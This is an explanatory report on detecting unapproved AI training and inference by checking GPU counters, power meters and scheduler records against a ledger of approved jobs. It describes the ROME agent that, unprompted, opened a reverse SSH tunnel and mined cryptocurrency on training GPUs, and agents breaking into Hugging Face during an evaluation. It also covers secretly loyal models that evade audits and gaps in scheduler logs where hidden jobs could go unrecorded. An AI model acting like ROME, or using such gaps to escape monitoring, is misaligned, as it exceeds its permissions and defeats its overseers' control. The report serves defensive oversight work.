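# Checking power draw and GPU records against approved jobs to detect off-books AI computing

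## Off-books compute use and the records that could reveal it

Organisations that build advanced AI models run them on clusters of thousands of specialised chips called GPUs, and normally decide beforehand which jobs those chips will run. Off-books compute use is training or inference that someone runs on an organisation's GPUs without approval, or under an approval given for something else. The basic way to detect it is to compare the list of approved jobs with the traces that computing leaves behind, such as electricity use or network traffic, and ask about any activity the approved jobs don't explain.

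### The machines and the people who control them

A GPU (graphics processing unit) performs the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but AI developers adopted them because neural networks need much the same arithmetic. GPUs sit inside servers, which are computers with their own ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Servers built for AI commonly hold eight GPUs, so a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have 1,250 servers. Its operator would keep accounts in GPU-hours, each meaning one GPU available for one hour, and the cluster would offer 240,000 GPU-hours a day.

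Most of those hours go to training or inference. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, by running the model on examples and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs together for weeks, and the GPUs exchange results constantly. Inference means using the model once its weights are fixed, for example to answer a question. One server can often handle a request alone, so inference splits easily into small pieces. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training that changes some of a finished model's behaviour, and it can be small. If someone in the imagined cluster secretly fine-tuned a model on ten servers for a week, the job would take 13,440 GPU-hours out of 1.68 million, or 0.8%.

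Staff on a large cluster usually submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that queues the work, finds free GPUs and starts each job when its turn comes. Many clusters also use a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a separate computer. Below that is firmware, code stored in the hardware components that runs before any operating system starts. Host access is administrative control of the machine that holds the GPUs, through its operating system, hypervisor or firmware. Cluster administrators need host access to do their jobs, but ordinary researchers usually don't have it.

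Software logs work well for detecting off-books jobs run by a researcher but badly for those run by an administrator. The scheduler records only the jobs submitted to it, so an administrator who logs in to a server and starts a program directly leaves no entry there. Monitoring software on the server may still register a busy GPU, but it gets its readings from the operating system and the GPU's driver, both of which the administrator controls. Someone who controls the hypervisor can start another virtual machine on the server and attach a GPU to it, where monitoring inside the first virtual machine can't reach it. Altered firmware could affect the readings that every layer above it uses. Copying logs to a separate machine protects existing entries but doesn't help when a job never produced one.

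### Three forms of off-books use

Any comparison uses the job ledger as its reference, which records who approved each approved job, on which GPUs, when, and what kind of work it is. Off-books use can depart from the ledger in three ways, and measurements can help detect some of them much more than others.

An administrator of the imagined cluster marks four servers as under repair and trains a model on them over a weekend. The GPUs are busy, but no job entry accounts for their use. Compute accounting is designed for this case. It measures total computing use and checks how much of it the declared jobs account for.

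A team can use an approved job to do unapproved work. For example, it might get approval to test a model on 64 GPUs for 48 hours, but spend the time fine-tuning a different model. The ledger lists 3,072 GPU-hours and the GPUs ran for 3,072 GPU-hours, so the totals match. To detect the switch, a checker needs evidence about the kind of work, which is harder to get than evidence about the amount.

**Someone may approve a job they should not approve**, such as a research director who signs off a run for their own purposes or a manager who approves work outside their remit. Instruments will not detect the problem because the hours, the GPUs and the kind of work all match the entry. Finding it requires rules about who may approve what, and a second person who reads the entries.

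A senior person has the least reason to bother with a job on no ledger. They can probably get an approval, or write one.

### Why insiders are the concern

An employee who mines cryptocurrency on company GPUs costs the company money, but an insider with private use of a very capable AI model is a larger worry. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use such models to seize control of a state. It identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely culprits. Two of the three routes it describes directly involve computing.

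One route is secret loyalty. Someone trains a model to advance one person's interests while it appears to serve its users normally. That model then helps build later models with the same loyalty, until one reaches an institution such as an army. This requires at least one training run, which uses GPU-hours. The other route is exclusive access, where a few people keep the strongest capabilities to themselves, perhaps by using a version of the model without the guardrails that make it refuse harmful requests. This route uses compute for inference, and replacing the staff of a weapons laboratory or a cyber-attack unit would take a great deal of it.

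Testing the finished model may not be enough to expose a secret loyalty. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models in a way that evades black-box auditing, which tests a model only by asking it questions and studying its answers. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams with a model's training data found its hidden objective and a team limited to black-box access did not. But auditors can inspect only the training data they are given. If a final round of fine-tuning never appeared on the ledger, its data would be missing too, and the audit would clear a model that no longer matches its records. This is probably the best argument for checking compute as well as models.

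As for who would do it, Forethought says the main threat "comes from insiders, especially senior executives" who hold or can demand the necessary permissions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the same view because senior executives and technical leads have direct access to training infrastructure, can bypass security and monitoring requirements, and will be among the last people automation replaces. The post also predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. These are arguments about opportunity, and neither work reports an executive who has done it.

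Forethought recommends that AI developers log internal use of their models and later review the logs in light of each user's role and duties, because some misuse only shows up as a pattern over many sessions. Malicious fine-tuning is harder to detect, because any fine-tuning process could produce a model that breaks its original rules, and technical staff routinely fine-tune models for research. The report calls for more research on this problem and raises the possibility of logging all fine-tuning. It also recommends that developers disclose who uses AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. Trusted outsiders would get the details for high-stakes uses, the public would get a redacted version, and independent auditors would have enough access to verify the information.

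A log of fine-tuning jobs is still a software record, and an insider with host access could run a job that never appears in it. Forethought's report calls for security that holds against even the most senior insiders. That seems to require some evidence from outside the software those insiders control, though this is an inference from the report's premises.

There are real objections to relying on this monitoring. The coup scenario assumes AI far beyond the systems available when the report came out in April 2025, and readers who doubt that such systems will arrive will not find the argument pressing. A leader determined to seize power could also switch the monitoring off. Forethought concedes this but argues that many people would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards would prevent a good share of attempts. That seems right about deterrence, though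 it is a guess about psychology. Forethought also accepts that many security measures could slow researchers down or create legal risk, and stored logs are one source of that risk.

Forethought notes that reviewing a model's outputs afterwards only helps much when a plotter needs many bad responses from it. This is the objection most relevant to compute records, which have a similar limit. They are far more likely to reveal months of heavy private inference than a fine-tuning job the size of the 0.8% example, and a job that small might be enough to create a secret loyalty.

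### Known cases, and what exposed them

There is no known public case of an employee at a frontier AI developer running a secret training job. The nearest documented cases involve cryptocurrency mining and outsiders with stolen access. Mining falls outside the definition of off-books compute use because it is neither training nor inference. It is still a fair guide to how such use works, because the miner diverts the same machines from approved work and has the same reasons to hide it.

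The clearest insider case comes from two US supercomputing centres funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) describes an authorised user who mined Bitcoin with computing time meant for NSF-funded projects. One centre noticed aberrant behaviour in his account on a weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. Staff cut the connection and at first considered whether the account had been stolen, but when they contacted the user, he said that he had started the processes himself. insideHPC's *Researcher Suspended for Mining Bitcoins with NSF-Funded Supercomputer* (2014) quotes the Inspector General's report to Congress, which valued the misused computing at more than $150,000. Fox News' *NSF suspends researcher who misused supercomputers to mine bitcoins* reported from the same document that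 the bitcoins were worth between $8,000 and $10,000. The mining therefore returned at most about one dollar for every fifteen dollars of computing, which is worthwhile only when someone else pays. The researcher said that he was running tests, but neither university had authorised any, and both noted that he might have taken steps to conceal the work.

A member of Harvard University lost access to its research computers in February 2014 over a similar operation that mined dogecoin, another cryptocurrency, according to a Harvard Crimson story that Bitcoin Magazine quoted. The magazine said of the NSF case that the miner might have hidden his logins but would have struggled to hide the supercomputer's power consumption. That is plausible for a machine that would otherwise stand idle, but much less obvious for one that already runs near capacity. In the NSF memorandum, the account and its foreign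 connection were what drew attention.

In one case, the source was an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, rather than a person. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained the agent, ROME, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. When the violations kept recurring with no clear pattern in time, the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their system records and the logs of the training episodes. Each time, the odd traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was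 calling tools and executing code.

Without being prompted to, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from inside a network to an outside address that lets someone outside get back in. It also used some of the GPUs provided for training for mining. The developers report that the first signal came from security monitoring and that their training curves had not shown the activity. They don't say how many GPU-hours were lost, so it is unclear from this case whether compute accounting would have caught it. The training run was an approved job, but part of its hardware was being used for other work.

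Records of an agent's own actions might not have sufficed either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) analyses the ROME case under a scheme in which an agent's operator promises to stay within a list of permitted targets and a checker compares that promise with records of the agent's tool calls. The scheme could have flagged a tunnel opened through a tool that logs its destination, but it would have missed one opened inside a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. It would also have missed the GPU use unless that went through a tool call.

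Disguised jobs also turn up on public platforms. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a security study of sites where people publish ready-to-run AI applications, found mining code in 43 applications, 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate that offered to enlarge images. Some of the 43 tried to hide the miner from anyone who listed the running programs, and researchers found the miners only by looking inside the applications.

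Thieves have meanwhile turned from mining to AI models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* summarises findings from Google's threat-intelligence group and its incident-response firm, Mandiant, on criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and the largest bills in Mandiant's 2026 cases reached $1 million. In one incident an attacker made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours. The theft shows up as a spike in charges, which the researchers contrast with the slower losses from illicit mining. But one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

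Most of that theft is inference on a cloud provider's GPUs. Two incidents come closer to off-books use of machines the victim controls. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects an allegedly China-linked group of installing open-weight models, which anyone can download, in the cloud systems of organisations it had broken into. Running a private copy would keep the group's prompts away from the monitoring that commercial AI services apply. In April 2026 another attacker used an exposed access token to set up powerful GPU machines at a victim's expense. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got in a similar way and also switched on AI services and requested a larger GPU quota to continue the unauthorised work.

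Off-books use is easier to overlook where legitimate use is heavy, as eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* points out for universities and medical research centres. It advises tracing any sudden GPU use to a known owner and an approved project, which amounts to an informal job ledger.

Even a good ledger would miss misconduct inside approved work. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a sanctioned evaluation, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The job totals alone would therefore probably have looked normal.

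In cases where the cause of discovery is public, it was usually something that crossed the organisation's boundary, such as a foreign connection, a firewall alert or an invoice. A secret training job inside an AI developer need not cross that boundary, because the data and model are already inside and a developer that owns its GPUs gets no itemised bill when one of them changes tasks. The absence of public cases at frontier developers is therefore only weak evidence about whether such jobs have happened there.

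### Five kinds of record

A checker who wants to catch a job that never leaves the building has to look at what computing does to the machines and their surroundings. Five kinds of record can stand beside the job ledger:

- **GPU counters** are readings that each GPU reports about itself, such as utilisation, memory use, temperature and power.
- **Off-chip meters** measure electricity outside the GPU and its host, on a power cable, a rack or the building's supply, where host access alone does not give control of the sensor.
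- **Network records** show how much data passed between which machines and when, which matters because training across many servers depends on constant exchange.
- **Attestation** is a signed statement from the hardware about the firmware and software that the machine loaded.
- **Re-execution** means running a sample of the declared work again to confirm that it happened and what it cost.

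## Listing approved jobs and accounting for every GPU-hour

Those records are useful only if the job ledger is specific enough to reveal a mismatch. An entry such as "research, 64 GPUs, two days" would fit almost anything those GPUs could do in two days.

### What a ledger entry needs

The table below shows a completed entry for the earlier example of a team that gets approval to test one model but fine-tunes a different one.

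| Field | Imagined entry | What a checker can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Safety test of a model before release | Ask to see the test results |
| Approver | Head of evaluations, who did not request the job | Check that this person may approve this kind of work |
| Exact GPUs | Serial numbers of 64 GPUs in 8 servers | Find the counters, meters and network ports for those machines |
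| Start and end | Monday 09:00 to Wednesday 09:00 | Count the GPU-hours and look for activity outside them |
| Kind of work | Inference | Compare it with the pattern of power use and traffic |
| Expected power range | 4 to 7 kW per server | Look into readings outside the range |
| Model and code identifiers | Hashes of the weights and the program | Re-run a sample with the same files |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The ledger can use a hash to identify a model without storing a copy of it. The weights change constantly during training, so a training entry would need hashes of the starting weights and the code, plus a new hash each time the team saves a copy of the model. A hash only shows what the team promised to run, so checking that they ran it requires attestation or re-execution.

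An entry usually can't be completed at approval, because the scheduler picks the machines when the job starts. The entry therefore gives an approved limit, such as "up to 64 GPUs for 48 hours", and a later line lists the servers the job received. If one server fails and the job moves to another, the ledger needs another line. Otherwise the failed server's hours look approved and the replacement's hours look unexplained.

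Long-running inference services are harder to check. A chatbot might occupy 2,000 GPUs for months under one approval, and its operator could attribute any level of activity on them to serving customers. The entry for a service like this needs daily figures, such as how many tokens (word fragments) the service produced, so that a checker can estimate how many GPU-hours it needed.

### What schedulers record and what they miss

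The scheduler can supply many of these facts automatically. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research clusters, stores each job's user, servers, and start and end times. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run online services, places containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) on servers and keeps a description of each, including the number of GPUs requested. Neither system records what the program computed, or who approved a job and why unless the organisation adds fields for the approval. Kubernetes also deletes its event history after an hour by default, so operators need to copy the entries elsewhere to keep them.

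Slurm's usage reports put every hour of every machine Slurm knows about into a category, but none of the categories is for unexplained use. Nielsen (2021), in *Determining Cluster Usage Rate*, a thread on the Slurm users' mailing list, posted a daily report for a cluster called Niflheim. It put 98.22% of processor time on 13 May 2021 under "allocated", 0.11% under "down" and 1.67% under "reserved", which at that time meant machines that stood empty because the waiting jobs were too large or too long to start on them. If an administrator had run a private job on a server that Slurm listed as down, its hours would have been part of the 0.11%, and the figures would still have added up to 100%.

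"Allocated" time in Slurm's reports isn't necessarily busy time, either. Ubuntu's copy of the Slurm 19.05 manual defines it as time when servers had active jobs or an active reservation, so a reserved server can count even if nobody runs anything on it. Maintenance reservations are a more serious problem, because Slurm's report counts jobs inside them as planned downtime unless the administrator sets an option to track them separately. The job's own record stays in Slurm's database, but the daily summary shows the server as under maintenance.

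Other work never reaches the database at all. Slurm's reports cover the jobs saved there, as NOAA's *Sreport*, a guide for users of the US weather agency's supercomputers, explains. The main gaps are these:

- **Interactive sessions.** A researcher can ask Slurm for a server and get a command prompt on it. Slurm records that the researcher held eight GPUs for six hours, but the job record does not show what they typed. An operator can block most direct logins by setting the machines to refuse people without a job there.
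- **Processes left behind.** A program can detach itself from the job that started it and keep running after the job ends. Slurm can use a Linux feature called control groups to catch these processes. Under a simpler tracking setting, a program can escape by starting a process group of its own. The GPU then stays busy while Slurm lists it as free, or works for two jobs at once when the next one arrives.
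- **Machines removed from the scheduler.** An administrator can tell Slurm or Kubernetes to place no new work on a server, which stays powered and connected. If the administrator deletes the server from Slurm's configuration, it drops out of the total as well. The report for the imagined cluster would then cover 1,249 servers instead of 1,250 and still add up to 100%.

The total number of GPUs therefore has to come from somewhere other than the scheduler, such as purchase records backed by a physical count.

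### Balancing one day

With an independent total, the account for any period is:

GPUs owned × hours = approved + confirmed idle + maintenance or failed + unexplained

One day on the imagined cluster might look like this:

| | GPU-hours | Share of capacity | Equivalent in servers running all day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 216,000 | 90.00% | 1,125 |
| Confirmed idle | 14,000 | 5.83% | 72.9 |
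| Maintenance or failed | 6,928 | 2.89% | 36.1 |
| Unexplained | 3,072 | 1.28% | 16 |
| Total | 240,000 | 100% | 1,250 |

The approved figure comes from the ledger and the list of servers each job received, not from Slurm's "allocated" column. An hour counts as "confirmed idle" only if there is evidence that the GPU did nothing, such as a low reading on an off-chip meter. A missing job entry isn't enough, since an off-books job wouldn't have an entry either. Maintenance hours need a repair ticket, ideally from someone other than the administrator who took the server out of service.

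The unexplained remainder usually comes mostly from bad bookkeeping. Suppose every server on the imagined cluster changes jobs twice a day, and each change leaves five minutes recorded under neither job. That alone produces about 1,670 unexplained GPU-hours a day, over half the remainder in the table. Engineers also run quick hardware tests without telling anyone. An organisation that starts keeping this account will probably spend its first weeks finding causes like these, and it won't know what a normal remainder is until it has found them.

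### What the remainder could do

To see how much computing 3,072 GPU-hours represents, suppose each GPU can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, which is roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose also that it achieves 40% of that:

3,072 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ operations a day

The 40% is an assumption. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assumes 34% for a very large training run, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly 50% as common in training. Newer GPUs do more per hour than the H100, so the same remainder on a newer cluster would represent more computing.

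A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 4.4 × 10²¹ operations a day, the remainder would take about 60 years to reach that threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million GPU-hours, which the 16 servers would take about 115 years to supply. This is longer because their figures imply about half as many useful operations per GPU-hour. On either estimate, the remainder is too small to train a frontier model from scratch.

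Fine-tuning, however, could fit within one day's remainder. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, for example 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, would take about 29 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, or under four hours on one server. Small jobs tend to run less efficiently, and someone trying to build a hidden loyalty would probably need several attempts, but even ten times as many GPU-hours would be only a tenth of one day's remainder.

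The same GPUs could also run private copies of a model. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, but generating text often uses only a small share of a GPU's computing capacity. Baker and colleagues estimate that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. At 5%, the 16 servers could produce about 4 billion tokens a day from the 70-billion-parameter model, enough for roughly 900 copies each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. The servers could run fewer copies of a larger model. Whether 900 copies matter depends on what each one can do, but they might matter a great deal for the exclusive-access route in Forethought's report.

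### How compute accounting developed

Heim and colleagues introduced compute accounting as a job for cloud companies, although Baker and colleagues trace earlier uses of the term to papers from 2020 and 2022. The method estimates how much computing a customer used, regardless of the type of work. No single job can be larger than the total, so the total is useful even if the provider can't identify any job. Providers can get a rough figure from billing data by multiplying the hardware's peak speed by the time the customer had it and by an assumed utilisation rate. Readings from the chips and their power supply can then refine the estimate.

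Heim and colleagues also worried about customers who split one training run across several providers to stay under a reporting threshold. They compare this kind of disguise to "structuring" in banking, where someone breaks a large transfer into smaller ones to avoid triggering a report. Inside a single organisation, the equivalent would be a string of approvals, each too small to need senior review. Adding up ledger entries by requester and by model hash would help catch this.

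In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) turned the estimate into an argument that one country could make to another. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors check it, and the operator argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Inspectors can confirm that a declared job took place by re-running part of it, but some evidence only rules out certain uses. For example, if 128 chips have fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else, they can't efficiently join a large training run, so inspectors don't need to know what the chips are doing.

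That second kind of evidence is of little use against insiders. The imagined remainder is 128 GPUs, few enough that a treaty on large training runs could reasonably ignore them. But 128 GPUs with fast links to each other would be enough for secret fine-tuning or private inference. An organisation checking its own staff therefore has to show what the GPUs actually did. Its checkers, however, can look at code that rival states would never show each other.

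In a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues extend the term beyond estimating use to include comparing the sources of computing with its declared uses. They argue that this works better for computing than for data or algorithms, because AI chips are specialised and physically conspicuous. They are concerned with misuse of thousands of chips over several months, a much larger scale than the 16 servers in the example.

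The GPU-hour balance counts every hour an approved job occupies as explained, even if the work could have finished much sooner. Suppose a training job holds 1,024 GPUs on the imagined cluster for ten days, or 245,760 GPU-hours, and the checker has confirmed that the training needed 3 × 10²³ operations. Baker and colleagues address this weakness with three ways to estimate how much of the GPUs' time or activity that work explains.

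**Assume the job ran efficiently.** The checker divides the operations needed by what a GPU can do in an hour at a high but realistic utilisation:

GPU-hours explained = operations needed ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × assumed utilisation)

At 50% utilisation, the job explains about 167,000 GPU-hours and leaves 79,000 unexplained. But if the team ran at 34%, the work accounts for all ten days. The formula can't distinguish an honest, inefficient team from one that finished in just under seven days and used the rest for something else. Assuming a low utilisation would avoid falsely flagging the first team, but it would also let the second hide about three days of other work. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that teams achieve in practice, and even helping honest operators to reach it. An organisation checking its own jobs could probably do better by timing a short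 trial run before approval and recording the speed in the ledger.

A checker needs to compare the operations that training requires with all the operations the hardware performs. The second number is often larger because training code discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone could hide other computing in this difference. In training, each batch of examples goes forward through the model and then backward to work out the corrections, and the forward pass is about a third of the work. If a job that needs 3 × 10²³ operations repeats every forward pass, the GPUs perform about 4 × 10²³. A checker who allowed for no repetition would find about 10²³ unexplained operations in an honest job. A checker who allowed for full repetition would let a team that had secretly turned it off hide about 10²³ operations of other work.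 Banning repetition would remove this difference but make training substantially less efficient. The problem mostly disappears for inference, where the two counts are normally the same, but the checker still has to estimate total operations from measurements such as power, which is difficult.

One way to account for GPU-hours is to count only the hours in which power use or data traffic matched the pattern expected of the declared job. This could catch a job that finished early, because the pattern would change. Baker and colleagues warn that someone might do the declared work in fewer GPU-hours while preserving its pattern.

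All three need a verified figure for the declared work, so the ledger has to identify the model and code. For training, the first two also make conflicting assumptions, because a team that recomputes nothing is usually not training as efficiently as it could.

### Judging a shortfall against its error

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory. For a given area and period:

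Material unaccounted for = (starting stock + additions − removals) − ending stock

For a site that handles countable items, the difference should be zero, and any other result points to a problem that needs investigating. For a site that handles material in bulk, such as powder, the IAEA expects a nonzero difference because every measurement has some error. Inspectors combine the errors into a standard deviation, which measures how far the difference would typically be from zero if nothing were missing. They typically treat a difference as significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations.

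The IAEA's standard figures for the expected error are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste storage. With a 1% error, a reprocessing plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakes has a standard deviation of 8 kg. That is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. If the alarm goes off at two standard deviations, the theft of 8 kg would trigger it only about one time in six. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) when a thief doesn't falsify the records and relies on the error being large enough to cover the loss.

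Each GPU-hour belongs to a particular GPU with a serial number, so a checker should be able to trace the imagined remainder to 16 particular servers or to a list of short gaps on many servers. Operations are harder to account for because a checker has to estimate them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, according to a remark that Baker and colleagues quote. A daily swing of that size could hide the whole 1.28% remainder. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep the main account in GPU-hours and to use operations for questioning particular jobs.

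The GPU-hour account still contains errors. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which shrinks as measurements accumulate, from systematic error, which doesn't. Clocks that are sometimes a little fast and sometimes a little slow produce random error. The five minutes lost at every job change are a systematic error, and they will add 1,670 GPU-hours of error a day until the account lists them separately.

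Nuclear accounts also have entries, such as measured discards and transfers to waste, that someone could use to bring the shortfall to a convenient value. The IAEA calls these entries "MUF tuners". The obvious equivalents for GPUs are maintenance and idle time. If an administrator of the imagined cluster listed 52 servers as under repair instead of 36, the unexplained remainder would fall from 3,072 GPU-hours to zero. So the checker should watch for changes in maintenance and idle time as well as in the remainder.

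The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, based on what it takes to make a weapon, regardless of the plant's size. A tolerance for unexplained compute should likewise be based on the smallest misuse that matters, rather than on a percentage that sounds small. There doesn't seem to be an agreed figure for GPUs, so each organisation would have to choose one.

The secret fine-tuning job in the earlier example, which runs on ten servers for a week, uses 1,920 GPU-hours a day and would fit easily inside the imagined remainder. If the organisation sets its alarm at three standard deviations and wants a 95% chance of noticing the job on its first full day, the standard deviation of the daily account can't exceed about 410 GPU-hours, or 0.17% of capacity. That is slightly tighter than the IAEA expects of an enrichment plant. A weekly account can tolerate larger daily errors, with a standard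 deviation of about 1,100 GPU-hours, because the job adds up to 13,440 GPU-hours over the week while random daily errors partly cancel. The IAEA similarly tracks the cumulative difference over several periods, since someone may take material in small amounts. The drawback of a weekly account is that the alarm goes off only after the job has finished.

The 29 GPU-hour job would use about 15% of its server's daily capacity but only about 0.01% of the cluster's, which is too little for any cluster-wide tolerance to catch. The organisation should therefore balance each server's GPU-hours separately before adding them up, which is the main reason for the ledger to name exact GPUs. Even a per-server balance would miss the job if someone ran it during another job's approved hours.

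## Reading the GPU's own counters

To balance GPU-hours for each server, a checker has to know whether its GPUs were actually idle, under repair, or busy with the approved job. The easiest evidence to collect comes from the GPUs' own counters, which take almost no effort to read and can show within seconds that a supposedly idle server has started work. But some counters measure less than their names suggest, and the usual tools for reading them run on a machine that the administrator controls.

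### How operators collect the readings

Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, supplies two main tools for reading their counters. NVML (the NVIDIA Management Library) comes with the GPU's driver, and any program can call it to get current readings. The command-line tool nvidia-smi uses the same library. DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) is meant for clusters and adds detail about which parts of the chip are busy. Operators usually run a small program on each server that takes readings at fixed intervals, and they store the results in a central database.

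In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) read DCGM ten times a second on 319 GPUs in a university cluster. Their program used about 0.9% of one processor core and stored about 1.5 GB a day for each server, most of which had four GPUs. At the same rate, the imagined cluster would produce just under 4 TB a day. Reading once a second would cut that to a tenth.

Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely, even when the operating system has crashed. On many GPU servers it can read some of the GPU's sensors without going through the driver, so a checker could compare its readings with NVML's. It usually offers fewer readings, though, and the people who run the servers normally run the controllers too.

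The most common counters measure the following:

| Counter | What it measures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU utilisation | Share of the last sample period in which at least one program ran on the GPU | How much of the GPU the program used |
| Memory utilisation | Share of the period in which programs read or wrote GPU memory | How full the memory was |
| Memory used | How much memory programs have reserved | Whether they are using it |
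| Power draw | Electricity going into the GPU board | Which program caused it |
| Temperature | Heat at the sensor | Sudden changes, because heat lags behind work |
| Clock speeds | How fast the processors and memory are running | Whether they are doing anything useful |
| PCIe traffic | Data moving between the GPU and the rest of the server | Data on direct links between GPUs |

### Why GPU utilisation isn't work done

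Nvidia's reference page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines the two utilisation figures and gives a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second. GPU utilisation only records whether something was running. A GPU has many processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, that can work at the same time, and Nvidia's A100 has 108. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a program using just one of these blocks could still register as 100% utilisation. They demonstrated this with a test program that looped endlessly on a chosen number of blocks, then found the same kind of overestimate in real jobs.

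A genuine utilization reading of 0% for a whole day is good evidence that a GPU was idle, but a reading of 100% is weak evidence of how hard it worked. If an approved job already shows 100%, a second program on the same GPU won't change the reading.

DCGM has a better measure, SM activity, which accounts for how many blocks are busy. On this measure, half of the 7,399 jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues studied over ten days in autumn 2024 averaged below 5%, and the whole cluster averaged 29%. Jobs that never used their GPUs held 2.82% of the reserved GPU time. The same share on the imagined cluster would be about 6,100 of its 216,000 approved GPU-hours a day, twice the unexplained remainder. A frontier developer probably wastes less than a university where 95% of jobs ask for a single GPU. Still, hidden work could fill any idle approved hours without showing up in the GPU-hour balance.

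Even SM activity doesn't measure arithmetic. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates it from the clock speed and the activity of the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. After a correction, the estimate was accurate to within two percentage points in 3,500 controlled tests on two types of data-centre GPU. On 608 production training jobs, its correlation with the efficiency reported by the jobs' own software was 0.78. Some of the disagreement came from two errors in how that software counted operations, which were found through the comparison.

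This is close to what compute accounting needs, because it estimates the operations the hardware performed without relying on the team's own count. But its correlation of 0.78 with the reported figures means that it accounts for only about 60% of their variation. It would probably catch a job running at half its expected efficiency, and it did catch a 2.5-fold drop in one training project. It seems much less likely to catch a team that secretly added 10% more work to a job.

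### How accurately GPUs report their power

Power draw tracks how hard a GPU is working more closely than utilisation does. Modern Nvidia GPUs measure it with small resistors on the circuit board, and anyone can read the result through nvidia-smi. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the accuracy of these readings on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. They ran a program that switched sharply between high and low power. For the GPUs they could physically reach, they also put an external meter between the power supply and the card.

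Under a steady load, the readings were usually within 5% of the meter's. Nvidia's documentation had specified an error of 5 watts, but 5% of a 700-watt draw is 35 watts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia documentation that gives the error as 5%. Each GPU's error was nearly proportional to its power draw, so an operator could compare the GPU with an external meter once and correct most of the error afterwards. Across thousands of GPUs the errors might average out, although Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

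The timing error is worse. On the A100 and H100, the sensor can average power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. On the H100, this applies to the "instant" reading, while the default reading averages over one second. Repeated runs of the same short program on one A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. Yang and colleagues also calculated the energy used by nine ordinary benchmark programs. When they ran a program once and took the readings at face value, the average error was 39%. Repeating the program, inserting short pauses and correcting for the sensor's delay cut that to about 5%.

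A checker can't repeat someone else's job or insert pauses into it. But a job that lasts for hours produces thousands of readings, and much of the timing error should cancel out unless the job's cycle happens to line up with the sensor's. Deliberately exploiting the gaps would be hard, because the sensor starts its cycle when the machine boots and users can't control it or synchronise with it.

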